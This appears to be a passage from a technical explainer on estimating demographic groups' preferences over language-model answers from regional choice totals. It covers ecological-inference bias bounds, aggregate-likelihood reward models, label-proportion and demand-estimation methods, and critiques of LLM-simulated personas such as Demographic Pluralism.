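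- **S** is the typical size of the regression's errors multiplied by the typical size of the weights. The developer can calculate it from the data.
- **ρ** lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the two links line up. Setting it to 1 gives the worst case.

A worked example in seine's *Sensitivity analysis for ecological inference*, a guide to the researchers' software, uses votes from Southern counties in 1968. After adjustment, the estimated share voting for Richard Nixon was 50 points higher among White adults than among Black adults. The guide's figures imply that S is about 1.055. Suppose that a hidden trait explained half of the remaining variation in Nixon's vote and that q was 0.2. Then K₁ is 0.707, K₂ is 0.5, and the bias is at most

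1 × 1.055 × 0.707 × 0.5 ≈ 0.37.

Such a trait could account for 37 of the 50 points, so it could not by itself eliminate the gap.

Because few people can judge whether a q of 0.2 is large, the researchers suggest benchmarking. The analyst leaves out each known trait in turn and calculates how strong a confounder it would have been if unmeasured. In the 1968 data, the strongest by far was the state a county belongs to. A hidden trait of that strength could bias the Nixon gap by about 40 points in the worst case, but leaving out the state changed the estimate by only 7 points because its two links did not line up closely. The bound can therefore be far larger than the likely error.

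The analysis can also produce a single number, the robustness value. If K₁² and q are both below it, the bias is too small to account for the whole estimate. The robustness value was 0.38 for the Nixon gap and 0.11 for the Wallace gap. The low value for Wallace was a useful warning, because that estimate had the wrong sign even after adjustment, showing Black adults as 14 points more likely to vote for him.

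*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* applies the analysis to three cases and reaches a different conclusion in each:

- **The Wallace vote.** The estimate again had the wrong sign, at about 10 points. A hidden trait as strong as the state could cause a bias of nearly 100 points, so the estimate settles nothing.
- **North Carolina.** A hidden trait as strong as any of the measured ones would add less than 10 points of bias. The researchers could not think of one strong enough to eliminate the gap, and they remained confident that Black and White voters differ.
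- **Ticket splitting.** The possible biases were small, but so was the estimate, at about one percentage point. Further traits could reasonably change it.

The North Carolina result is much better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size. The estimate was about 10 points too large, so the real bias was at least as big as any of the benchmarks suggested. McCartan and Kuriwaki warn that benchmarks place no limit on the actual confounder. Using them as a limit would require assuming that unmeasured traits resemble the measured ones.

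The formula also can't usefully bound one kind of confounding. If people's preferences respond to the composition of their region itself, the hidden trait predicts composition perfectly, and K₂ becomes infinite. Ticket splitting seems to follow that pattern. Suppose hundreds of regions lay exactly on the line from the three-region example. The regression would have no errors, S would be zero, and the formula would give a maximum bias of zero for any weaker confounder. Yet the true gap could still be 34 points instead of 50.

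### From votes to judgments of model answers

The accounting identity and the formula for regression's error apply to any choice between two options, whether they are candidates or answers from a language model.

The direction of the error is less certain to transfer. Neighbours, local media and decisions about where to live may all make a political group more distinctive where it is concentrated. Preferences about a model's answers on abortion or immigration could well follow the same pattern. Older people's preference for short answers seems less likely to depend on how many older people live nearby. A developer with thousands of comparisons may therefore find exaggerated gaps on some subjects but not others, and won't be able to tell which from the regional totals.

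The size of the error could easily be greater for feedback. In North Carolina, the researchers knew each precinct's composition exactly, because race and party came from the same records. They also had thousands of precincts, and residential segregation made these differ widely in racial composition. Sex and age vary much less from place to place, which enlarges the bias as well as the standard error. As an approximation, the error in the estimated gap is

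correlation between support and composition × (spread of support / spread of composition),

where the correlation and the spread of support are those within groups. Suppose that support typically varies by 10 points between regions. For a group whose share varies by 20 points, a correlation of 0.01 produces an error of half a point. For women, whose share might vary by 1 point, the same tiny correlation produces an error of 10 points.

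Tests on other kinds of data give more reason to trust ranges than single figures. Jiang and colleagues tested their bounds on datasets from public health and sociology as well as politics, so the high success rate does not depend on voting behaviour alone. But these datasets averaged 5,165 areas each, while the average question in GlobalOpinionQA covers about 14 countries.

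## Fitting reward models for groups from regional choice shares

Each estimate so far covers one pair of answers. If 80 percent of group A prefers answer 1 to answer 2, the developer still doesn't know how A would judge answers to a new prompt. To predict this, the developer needs a reward model for each group. The developer can train these models on regional feedback after specifying how their scores produce a region's choice share.

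### The mixture likelihood

For a given question, let d_A be group A's reward for answer 1 minus its reward for answer 2, and let d_B be the same gap for group B. Write σ(z) for the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−z). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a member of A chooses answer 1 with probability σ(d_A). In a region where A's share of the feedback-givers is x, the accounting identity then gives

expected choice share = xσ(d_A) + (1 − x)σ(d_B).

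Each additional group adds a term to the formula. In the three-region example, reward gaps of 1.39 for A and −0.85 for B, which correspond to support of 80 and 30 percent, reproduce all three choice shares. The formula assumes constancy, because each group's gap is the same in every region. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mixture for a single population made up of several "user types", each with its own rewards.

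To fit the gaps, the developer also needs to know how far a regional total can differ from its expected value by chance. Region 3 has 60 members of A and 40 of B. If they choose independently, the expected number of supporters is 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.3 = 60, and the variance is 60 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 18. Any total from about 52 to 68 would be unsurprising.

The exact probability of a total is easy to calculate when group membership is the only recorded trait, because the developer only has to add up the possible splits of the supporters between A and B. It becomes impractical when each person has their own age, income and other traits, since there are more than 10²⁸ ways to pick 60 supporters out of 100 people. Rosenman and Viswanathan (2018), in *Using Poisson Binomial GLMs to Reveal Voter Preferences*, avoid this sum by approximating the total with a bell curve. If k people chose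 answer 1, μ is the expected number and V is the variance, a region adds

−½ ln V − (k − μ)² / (2V)

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The developer adds this up over all regions and questions and looks for the rewards that make the sum as large as possible.

### The fitting procedure

The search can start with every reward at zero, which gives everyone a 50 percent chance of choosing either answer. In the example, this predicts 50 supporters in each region, too many in regions 1 and 2 and too few in region 3. Region 3 has the most members of A, so the first adjustment raises A's reward gap and lowers B's. The developer then recalculates the predictions and repeats the adjustment until the likelihood stops rising. With 100 people per region, the best fit is about 82 percent for A and 29 percent for B, slightly more extreme than the regression estimates because the likelihood slightly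 favors less random choices. With thousands of people per region, this effect becomes negligible and the fit approaches 80 and 30 percent.

Rosenman and Viswanathan used the method on the 2016 presidential election in Pennsylvania. They had vote totals for 7,141 precincts and a file describing each registered voter, and they compared a logistic regression with a small neural network. When they held out 30 percent of the precincts, the neural network explained 83.5 percent of the variation in the vote there, and the logistic regression explained 78.9 percent. When they held out whole counties, the neural network explained only 58.6 percent, and the logistic regression explained 75.8 percent. Reward models are also neural networks, usually far larger ones, so a developer should test a fitted model on regions from areas left out of its training data.

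The researchers also checked predictions in precincts where at least 90 percent of voters chose the same candidate. In precincts Hillary Clinton won, the logistic regression gave voters an average 79.6 percent chance of voting for her, which is at least 10.4 points too low. In precincts Donald Trump won, it gave voters an average 18.9 percent chance of voting for Clinton, which is at least 8.9 points too high. One likely reason is that people with the same recorded traits vote differently in different places, and the model uses only county averages to account for this.

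A second problem is that the search can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. *Some New Results for Poisson Binomial Models* (Rosenman, 2019) shows that the likelihood can have such peaks, but is well behaved near the true values if there are many precincts and their voters differ enough. With fewer than ten precincts, simulations readily produced best fits with infinite coefficients. This would also happen in the three-region example if region 3's choice share were 75 percent. The regression estimate for A would be about 106 percent, and the likelihood would keep rising as A's reward gap grew without limit. Developers can prevent this by penalising large rewards, but the penalty then helps determine the estimates. This matters for GlobalOpinionQA, which has about 14 countries per question.

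The calculation is practical with enough regions. Fishman and Rosenman (2024), in *Estimating Vote Choice in U.S. Elections with Approximate Poisson-Binomial Logistic Regression*, fitted models to 544 statewide contests with over 1.75 billion votes and found the likelihood easy to maximise. Cannon and Rosenman (2026), in *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms*, used the method to estimate how racial groups voted in Los Angeles. Both papers assume that people choose independently once the model accounts for their recorded traits. If neighbours influence one another, real totals vary more than V implies, and the fit will look more certain than it is.

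### What shared parameters add

If the developer handled each of the 2,088 questions in the processed version of GlobalOpinionQA separately, they would have to estimate 4,176 support rates for two groups. A reward model replaces these with parameters that apply to every question. A simple one scores each answer by a weighted sum of features such as length and formality, with different weights for each group. With ten features, two groups need only 20 weights, which can also be used to score answers to new prompts.

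*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses this structure for individuals. Its model learns a common set of features from many people's comparisons, then fits only the weights for each new person. The error bound depends on both the number of people who gave feedback and the number of comparisons. Groups could replace individuals, and the number of regions would probably matter in a similar way, so thousands of questions would not make up for having only 14 countries.

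Shared weights can separate the groups even when there is only one region. Suppose length is the only feature and the developer has data only from region 2, where A makes up 30 percent of the people. On one question, answer 1 is 100 words longer than answer 2, and 45 percent of people choose it. On another, answer 1 is 200 words longer, and 39.1 percent choose it. If each group's reward gap is proportional to the difference in length, both figures fit only if 80 percent of A and 30 percent of B choose answer 1 on the first question.

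This result depends on the formula being almost exactly right. Suppose those support rates are correct, but an extra 200 words matters only 1.8 times as much as an extra 100. The second choice share would then be 40.2 percent instead of 39.1. A developer who still assumed that the effect doubles would find three solutions, with A's support on the first question at about 40, 51 or 71 percent. A change of about one point in one choice share would therefore be enough to keep the developer from recovering the true answer. The estimates rely less on the formula when composition varies widely between regions. A developer should check whether the groups' rewards change much when the features or the shape of the formula change.

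Sharing weights across questions also assumes that a group makes the same trade-offs on every subject. Older people might like short answers about the weather and long ones about medicine, and a single weight for length would average the two preferences. Adding questions reduces random errors but not errors that recur across questions. If city dwellers of all ages like informal answers and young people tend to live in cities, estimates from every question about tone will exaggerate young people's taste for informality.

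### Choice shares average across groups, but rewards do not

A region's choice share is the weighted average of its groups' support rates, but its reward gap is not the weighted average of their reward gaps. Suppose 25 percent of people choose answer 1 with probability 0.99 and the other 75 percent choose it with probability 0.30. The pooled choice share is

0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.30 ≈ 0.47,

so answer 1 loses, and a single reward model would score it 0.11 points below answer 2. The reward gaps within the two groups are ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60 and ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85. Their average is

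0.25 × 4.60 + 0.75 × (−0.85) ≈ +0.51,

so answer 1 wins on average reward. The logistic curve flattens near 0 and 100 percent, and a strong preference therefore adds much more to the average reward than to the choice share.

For the same reason, small errors in a high support rate become large errors in reward. If the smaller group's support were 95 percent instead of 99, the average advantage would fall from 0.51 to 0.10. At 92 percent, answer 2 would have the higher average reward. The estimates of Black voters' Democratic registration in the North Carolina test were off by about 10 points, more than enough to reverse this ranking. A developer who needs only the groups' support rates should therefore compare models on those rates instead of averaging rewards.

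### Whether known composition gets around an impossibility result

Shirali and colleagues want a single model that maximises the average reward across everyone. They show in Proposition 5.1 that no method can learn the ranking of answers by average reward from ordinary comparisons without annotator information, if there are at least two answers and two user types and choice probabilities change continuously with rewards. A method learns the ranking if, for any set of rewards, a finite number of comparisons is enough for it to get the ranking right more often than guessing would. Annotator information is anything about who made the judgments, such as their types or which judgments came from the same person.

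One of the proofs keeps the average reward gap fixed while concentrating it in fewer and fewer people. If everyone has a gap of +1, 73 percent choose answer 1. If 10 percent have a gap of +10 and the rest are indifferent, 55 percent choose it. If 1 percent have a gap of +100, again with the rest indifferent, the share is 50.5 percent. With an average gap of −1, the last two shares become 45 and 49.5 percent. Both sets of shares can get arbitrarily close to 50 percent, even though the two averages rank the answers in opposite orders.

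Another proof keeps the choice share fixed while the average reward varies. Two equally common types choose an answer with probabilities 2/3 + τ and 2/3 − τ, so the pooled share is always two thirds. The answer's average reward advantage rises from 0.69 when τ is close to zero to 1.41 when τ is 0.3. By combining such types, Shirali and colleagues construct populations that split evenly on every pair even though one answer has the highest average reward. For example, if four equally common types choose answer 1 with probabilities of about 97, 37, 33 and 33 percent, the pooled share is 50 percent, but answer 1 leads by 0.36 on average reward. Swapping the two answers reverses the ranking but leaves the pooled share at 50 percent.

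Known regional composition rules out these constructions if the types are the demographic groups. The developer would notice an influx of indifferent people because it would change the composition. The developer could also detect τ, because in a region where the first of the two types makes up 80 percent of the people, the choice share would be 67 percent when τ is zero and 85 percent when it is 0.3. Composition is a form of annotator information, even though it doesn't describe any individual. If regions vary enough and constancy holds, it identifies each group's support rate. If all members of a group also have the same reward gap, the support rates determine the average reward.

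However, people in the same demographic group rarely have identical preferences, so the impossibility result also applies within each group. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which 90 percent of people slightly prefer one answer, by 0.5 points, and the other 10 percent find it offensive, with a reward gap of −10.5. If all of these people belong to group A, 56 percent of A chooses the answer, which a developer would convert into a reward gap of +0.24, although the true average is −0.6. With perfect regional data, the developer could recover the 56 percent but could not detect the offended minority, because its members are also in A.

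In principle, the developer can test whether a group's members share one set of rewards. Under a single Bradley-Terry model, the chance that option 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 in separate comparisons equals the chance of the reverse cycle. If members have different rewards, the two chances can differ. But for an example mixture that Shirali and colleagues suggest, they are 4.8 and 4.9 percent, a difference that regional estimates could hardly detect.

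A more promising remedy is to use two judgments from each person. Shirali and colleagues show that these can be used to estimate approximately how much reward gaps vary between people. Suppose everyone in a region compares the same two answers twice, and half choose answer 1 each time. A quarter of the people will choose answer 1 both times if everyone is choosing at random, but half will if everyone has a firm opinion. A data provider could publish the number who chose it both times in each region without naming anyone.

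The proposition concerns the worst case, and the practical loss may be modest. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of people who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons agreed with the true average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs. Training on judgments that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9 percent. The model's errors could be larger when people disagree about whether an answer is offensive than when they disagree about its length.

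### Learning from label proportions

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem, called learning from label proportions. The training data come in batches, called bags, and the researcher knows the features of every item in a bag but only the proportion of items with each label. Here the bags are regions, the items are people and the labels are their choices. Brahmbhatt, Saket and colleagues (2023), in *Label Differential Privacy via Aggregation*, attribute recent interest in the problem partly to advertising systems that report outcomes only in aggregate. They also show that adding up labels does not by itself provide differential privacy, a standard guarantee that one person's data barely affect what is published. A provider that releases only regional totals may still need other protections.

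The developer can alternate between estimating individual choices and refitting the model. Suppose the current guess is 70 percent support in A and 35 percent in B. In region 3, this predicts 42 supporters in A and 14 in B, four fewer than the actual 60. The best estimates that match the total are 44.3 and 15.7, because A's number is more uncertain and so gets more of the adjustment. Doing the same in the other regions and adding up the estimates gives new support rates of 71.9 percent in A and 34.1 percent in B. Repeating the two steps increases the same likelihood used earlier. *A Universal Unbiased Method for Classification from Aggregate Observations* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) develops a general method of this kind. The method assumes that the reported total depends only on people's choices and that, given their features, people in the same bag (here, a region) choose independently.

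Other methods make assumptions that fit regional feedback poorly. *∝SVM for Learning with Label Proportions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier method, MeanMap, which assumes that items with the same label have the same mix of features in every bag. For feedback, this would require the supporters of answer 1 to have the same mix of groups in every region. But if 80 percent of A and 30 percent of B support that answer in every region, A accounts for 8 of the 35 supporters in region 1 and 48 of the 60 in region 3. MeanMap's assumption therefore contradicts constancy here, and the paper gives voting by region as an example of where it can fail.

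Their own method guesses a label for every item and looks for a boundary that separates the two labels by a wide margin while roughly matching each bag's proportions. They describe it as free of restrictive assumptions about the data. But when several guesses match the proportions equally well, the method favors the one with the widest margin, and people's opinions may not divide that way. The method also predicts only one label per item. If group membership is the only feature, it must give everyone in group A the same answer, so it can't represent 80 percent support within the group.

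These methods aim to predict individual outcomes, so researchers can test them where those outcomes are known. Rosenman used turnout totals from 396 precincts to predict which of 316,724 registered voters in Morris County, New Jersey, would vote. The bell-curve method outperformed the other aggregate methods tested. Turnout is convenient for testing because officials record who voted, but predicting it well doesn't prove that the method recovers which candidate or answer people prefer.

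### Demand estimation from market shares

Economists face this problem when they know how much of each product sold in each city but not who bought it. They start from the same kind of model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the Bradley-Terry reward model is a binary logit, a standard model of consumer choice. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published the best-known method in 1995 and applied it to car sales. Aviv Nevo later applied it to breakfast cereals, using each city's demographics to help explain why tastes differed. The method predicts a product's market share by averaging the choice probabilities of many simulated consumers, and consumers with different incomes or ages can value the product's features differently.

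The method adds a term that the mixture likelihood lacks, the local appeal of a product to everyone in a market. For two groups and two answers, the equation becomes

expected choice share = xσ(δ + D) + (1 − x)σ(δ),

where δ is answer 1's local appeal and D is the extra reward that A's members give it. Allowing δ to differ between regions relaxes constancy, since people in one region may all like an answer more than similar people elsewhere. But for any D, the developer can find a δ for each region that reproduces its choice share exactly. In the three-region example, all of the following fit perfectly:

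| A's extra reward, D | Local appeal in regions 1, 2 and 3 | Overall support in A | Overall support in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.62, −0.20, 0.41 | 53% | 43.5% |
| 1 | −0.73, −0.50, −0.17 | 66% | 37% |
| 2.23 | −0.85, −0.85, −0.85 | 80% | 30% |

The top row is the neighbourhood model and the bottom row is the constancy model. To choose between them, the developer again needs an assumption, this time about local appeal.

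Economists usually attribute part of a product's local appeal to its measured features and assume that the rest is unrelated to certain other variables, called instruments. They need instruments mainly because sellers charge more for products that people like, which makes price a misleading guide to taste. A model's answers have no price, so this problem does not arise. But if the developer uses composition to identify D, the unexplained part of local appeal must be unrelated to composition. Local appeal rises with A's share in the first two rows of the table, so only the last satisfies this assumption. The assumption is a form of conditional constancy, stated in terms of rewards.

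Berry, Cox and Haile (2026), in *Selective Turnout, Voting Policy, and Partisan Bias*, use richer data to weaken the assumption. They study elections to the US House of Representatives from 2016 to 2020, using the demographics and turnout of every registered voter and vote shares for precincts and districts. Their model gives each contest its own term for the candidates' relative appeal, which all precincts in that contest share. With about 300 precincts per contest, they can compare places that have different voters but the same candidates. They also let a person's preference depend on the party affiliation of neighbours in the person's own census tract and the ten nearest tracts. A developer with data from many small regions in each country could likewise give each country its own δ.

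Their model covers participation as well as choice by giving every voter an unobserved preference and cost of voting, drawn from a joint bell curve. They find that people with high costs tend to favour Democrats. A similar model could allow for people whose opinions affect whether they rate an answer, provided the developer knows who responded. The bell curve also lets people in the same demographic group have different preferences, which the basic mixture likelihood does not. The accuracy of the average reward then depends on how well the curve describes people with extreme preferences, such as the small minority who find an answer offensive.

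### Uses on language-model feedback

No published study appears to start from regional totals of judgments on a language model's answers and end with a reward model for each group, although there are published examples of the separate steps. Shirali and colleagues converted choice shares into rewards for real groups, using a Pew survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider buying an electric vehicle. But the survey recorded each respondent's political leaning, so the researchers could calculate the shares for Republicans, Democrats and others directly.

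*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) presents a method meant to keep group preferences separate while learning rewards for language-model answers. It uses 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 prefer concise answers, 20 prefer detailed ones and 20 prefer technical ones. Training does not use the raters' group labels, but it does use individual comparisons, and repeated comparisons reveal the groups. Researchers could adapt this design to regional feedback by distributing such raters unevenly across artificial regions and releasing only each region's totals. Because they would know the true group rewards, they could measure how much accuracy is lost through aggregation, and then how quickly the estimates get worse as raters' preferences begin to depend on where they live.

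## Using a language model's predictions in place of group data

A developer can ask a language model to predict group preferences instead of inferring them from regional totals. The developer describes a member of each group, asks the model how that person would answer, and averages the answers into a prediction for the region. This requires no feedback, so it also works for new questions and for places where nobody has run a survey. The most detailed version is Demographic Pluralism, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026.

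### How Demographic Pluralism works

The method takes a survey question and a country, and predicts the share of people who would choose each option.

1. **Choosing traits.** Every question uses age and sex. A language model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity would also affect the answers to that question in that country.
2. **Building groups.** The method combines the traits in every possible way. It estimates each group's share of the population with the shortcut of multiplying the separate totals.
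3. **Filtering.** It removes the impossible and implausible groups, then rescales the remaining shares to add up to 100 percent. On average, about 32 groups are left.
4. **Writing opinions.** For each group, the model invents one typical person with a name and a short biography. It then writes one to three opinions that this person might hold on the question.
5. **Predicting answers.** A language model receives the biography, one of the opinions and the question. The probabilities it gives to the answer options are the prediction for that opinion.
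6. **Averaging.** The method averages the predictions within each group, then averages the groups.

Let wᵢ be the weight of group i, mᵢ the number of opinions written for it, and Pᵢⱼ the probability of an answer under opinion j. The predicted share for that answer is

Σᵢ wᵢ × (1/mᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ.

When the weights are population shares, this weighted average has the same form as the accounting identity. The weights represent the country's composition and the inner averages represent group support rates, but here a language model supplies those rates.

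### How well it predicts national answers

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 country-question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. They measured error by the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted shares P and the actual shares Q. If M is the average of P and Q, the distance is

√(½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)).

A perfect prediction has a distance of zero. If people split evenly between two options, predicting 78 percent for one gives a distance of about 0.21, and predicting 85 percent gives about 0.27.

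The main competing method was introduced in *Modular Pluralism* (2024). It trains six small models on news and Reddit posts from the political left, centre and right. Each small model generates a comment on the question, and a larger model answers after it is given each comment in turn. The communities that produced the training texts are mostly American or Western, and the method improved on existing approaches most for the United States, by 25.8 percent, and least for Nigeria, by 9.3 percent. Adding a model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the error for Nigeria and Kenya by a further 6.7 percent on average.

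Demographic Pluralism had a lower error than Modular Pluralism with all four language models tested. Its error was 12.8 to 24.5 percent lower on the full dataset and 8.4 to 26.4 percent lower on a subset of 1,676 pairs about health and the environment.

Neither method learns from survey answers. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to reproduce the share of survey respondents in each country who gave each answer. To compare the approaches, Wu and colleagues set aside 1,191 questions for testing and used 730 others to train the method that learns from survey answers.

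| Method | Uses survey answers | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about the country directly | No | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Modular Pluralism | No | 0.305 | 0.316 | 0.308 | 0.315 |
| Training on survey answers | Yes | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | No | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism did better with three of the models and clearly worse with Mistral-7B. The Mistral result matters because the trained Mistral model has the lowest error in the table, and a developer with survey data could choose it. The trained Qwen2.5 model did worse than the untrained version. This suggests that its training went wrong, since Cao and colleagues improved all seven models in their own tests.

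*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) also uses survey answers. It creates up to 300 simulated people with varied attitudes, then uses regression to weight them so that their combined answers match a population's known totals. On 14 American surveys, its predictions for questions left out of the fitting were typically off by about 12 percentage points per answer option. In a test limited to 19 countries, Demographic Pluralism had a lower error than this method with all four language models.

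Demographic groups account for only part of Demographic Pluralism's reduction in error. With Qwen2.5-7B on the full dataset, asking about the country directly gave an error of 0.391. Writing one opinion for each demographic group reduced the error to 0.385, while writing several opinions for the country without demographic groups reduced it to 0.306. Combining demographic groups with several opinions gave 0.268. The order of these errors was the same for the other three models.

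One reason is that people often disagree. In 56.8 percent of the country-question pairs, no option received more than 60 percent of the answers. A model asked once tends to put most of its probability on a single option, but averaging several opinions spreads the probability out, whether or not the opinions belong to the right groups.

All four models are small by current standards, with at most 15 billion parameters. But the error rose when a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the biographies and opinions, from 0.268 to 0.279 on the full dataset and from 0.255 to 0.310 on the health and environment questions.

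### Why equal weights beat population weights

Wu and colleagues tried weighting groups by their estimated population shares and weighting them all equally. Equal weights did slightly better overall, by at most 0.008, although population shares might be expected to predict a national total best. A third scheme, which gives a group with share w a weight proportional to 1 − w, produced nearly the same results as equal weights. This is unsurprising with about 32 groups, because a group with 10 percent of the population gets a weight of 0.90 and a group with 1 percent gets 0.99.

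The researchers' explanation is that predictions for larger groups had larger errors, so population weights gave the worst predictions more influence. In the poorer countries in GlobalOpinionQA, the error was 13.8 percent higher for the largest third of groups than for the smallest third. But the pattern was weak. The correlation between a group's weight and its error never exceeded 0.14, and in richer countries it was close to zero on the full dataset.

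These errors measure how far each group's prediction was from the whole country's answers, not from the group's own answers. The result therefore shows that predictions for large groups were further from the national figure, which helps explain why giving those groups less weight improved the fit. It doesn't show that the predictions were less accurate for the groups themselves. The fit may also have improved because the population shares are rough, since they assume that traits are independent, or because equal weights let random errors in more of the groups cancel out.

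The test measured how well the average matched a national total, not whether equal weighting is fairer to minorities. A method can match that total while misrepresenting every minority. Under equal weighting, people's influence also depends on how the developer divides them into groups. In the researchers' Belgian example, people aged 65 or over make up about 24 percent of the estimated population but fill 13 of the 29 groups, so equal weights give them 45 percent of the influence. Dividing younger adults into three age bands would reduce that figure even if nobody's preferences changed. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about splitting one perspective in two, and Wu and colleagues themselves warn that equal weighting is "not a universal fairness rule".

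### Why matching the total does not validate the groups

One of the researchers' examples shows that an accurate total reveals little. In a survey in Pakistan, 60 percent of people agreed completely or mostly that protecting the environment should come before economic growth and jobs. Demographic Pluralism also predicted 60 percent, and its distance from the full set of answers was only 0.019.

The method had divided Pakistanis into four groups, all Muslim. Averaging the published predictions for each group gives the following figures.

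| Group | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 64 | 58% |
| Women aged 15 to 64 | 63% |
| Men aged 65 or over | 43% |
| Women aged 65 or over | 75% |

Because the groups count equally, swapping the predictions for older men and older women would not change the national figure. That figure is therefore not evidence that older women care more about the environment than older men. The 32-point gap comes from the opinions the model happened to generate. For the older man, it generated one opinion that put the environment first and two that stressed growth or balance. For the older woman, it generated two that put the environment first and one that did so with conditions. The method does not check whether real opinions occur in those proportions.

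The same problem arises in the three-region example. A language model could predict the earlier pattern, in which only 40 percent of group A prefers answer 1, and match all three choice shares even if the true figure were 80 percent. The regional totals can rule out only predictions outside the bounds.

Adjusting the predictions to match the totals does not solve this. Suppose the model predicts that support in region 3 is 70 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B, which implies a choice share of 54 percent, but the actual share is 60 percent. Adding 6 points to both groups corrects the total, but the 40-point gap between them still comes only from the model's prediction.

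Experiments show that simulated people can match a population's survey answers without resembling that population. Wang and colleagues built one set of simulated people for the United States and another for Hong Kong. When they reweighted the American set to match Hong Kong's survey answers, it predicted Hong Kong's answers to new questions better on average than the set made for Hong Kong. The Hong Kong set did better mainly on questions where the two places differed most. The researchers also prove that when one set of simulated people fits a population, other sets can fit it equally well. Their method uses no demographic data, so they suggest it as a benchmark that methods relying on such data should at least beat.

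Cao and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing the country named in each prompt with a randomly chosen one. Depending on the model, between 47 and 90 percent of the improvement from training remained. Much of what the models had learned was therefore how people answer surveys in general, rather than in a particular country.

The differences between groups thus come from associations the model learned in training. Relying on these associations is an assumption about groups, just as constancy is. It may be a better one in some cases, since training text contains information about what people think. But it is harder to examine, because nobody can list what a model associates with "Muslim women over 65".

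### Stereotyped and flattened groups

The invented biographies show one way stereotypes can enter. In the Belgian example, one group was university-educated Christian men of working age. The model turned this group into Pieter, a software engineer who "is a devout Christian and attends church regularly". The census category also includes people who never go to church, and they may hold different opinions.

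Simulated groups can differ too much from one another or too little. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured both errors across countries. They had four language models answer as 300 simulated people per country, using questions from the World Values Survey for six countries and a personality test for three. They calculated how far each country's answers were from the average of all the countries, and compared that distance with the same measure for real people.

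Divergence was 184 to 501 percent of the human level when the prompt gave only the person's country, and 14 to 59 percent when it gave a detailed profile with beliefs and habits. Divergence grows roughly with the square of the differences, so the country-only prompt made countries about 1.4 to 2.2 times as different as they really are, while the detailed profiles shrank the differences to about 40 to 80 percent of their true size.

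The detailed profiles nevertheless matched each country's answers best in most of the tests. The usual error measures barely increase when differences between countries are lost. When the researchers gave every country the same average in the real World Values Survey answers, the error was only 9.3 percent of the language models' typical error. A developer who picks the method with the lowest error could therefore pick the one that hides the most disagreement between countries.

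Some of the flattening may come from the study's design, because the traits in the detailed profiles came from the same list for every country. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. However, it distorted the differences about as much as a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. The study also compared countries rather than demographic groups.

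*Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with respondents to a national survey on media use. For groups defined by sex and age, the average error was 18.3 percentage points with Google's Gemini and 15.1 points with the Korean model EXAONE. On a typical question, Gemini's errors for the most overestimated and most underestimated groups were nearly 50 points apart, enough to reverse a comparison between groups. Part of the error for teenagers arose because the simulated teenagers were all 19, while the survey's group covered ages 10 to 19.

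*Necessary for What?* (2026), a study of the personal details researchers give to simulated respondents, also cites several evaluations in which models came close to overall opinion but misrepresented differences between groups. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) states that the right demographic mix is necessary but not sufficient for valid answers, and cites evidence that simulated members of a group disagree with one another less than real members do.

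Predicting individuals' answers requires more than demographics. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes a test on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, in which adding information from people's interviews and other survey answers raised the accuracy of predictions from 60.4 to 72.8 percent. People who answered the same questions again matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. The review also describes a study of European survey data in which some models reproduced group patterns despite limited agreement with individuals. Poor predictions of individuals therefore don't prove that the group figures are wrong, and a developer has to check those figures directly.

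### Checking the predictions against survey records

Researchers can measure a model's prediction error for each group when a survey's individual responses are public. Wu and colleagues did this for the 78.9 percent of groups covered by such data. Using Qwen2.5-7B, they found an average error of 0.267 for groups, compared with 0.211 for whole countries in the same data.

Writing several opinions per group instead of one reduced the error for countries by 32.9 percent and the error for groups by 29.9 percent. Where the country prediction was good, the group predictions also tended to be good, with a correlation of 0.80. These results are evidence that the method's success does not come only from errors that cancel out. Some of the remaining error is due to chance in the surveys. If 1,000 respondents fall evenly into 32 groups, each group has about 31 people. On a question with four options,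 even a perfect prediction would then typically be about 0.1 away from the group's recorded answers.

Even so, an error of 0.267 is large, and it doesn't show whether the method gets the differences between groups right. Suppose 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B prefer an answer. Predicting 50 percent for both erases the difference, but the error is about 0.035 per group. Predicting 45 percent for A and 55 percent for B reverses the difference, and the error is still about 0.07. A developer who wants to know which group likes an answer more should compare the predicted gaps with the real ones.

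The check also lacks an important comparison. The researchers tested their method against a version with one opinion per group, but not against the simplest alternative, assuming that every group answers as its country does. A developer with regional feedback already has the country's answers, and if those predict the groups' answers equally well, the simulated groups add nothing.

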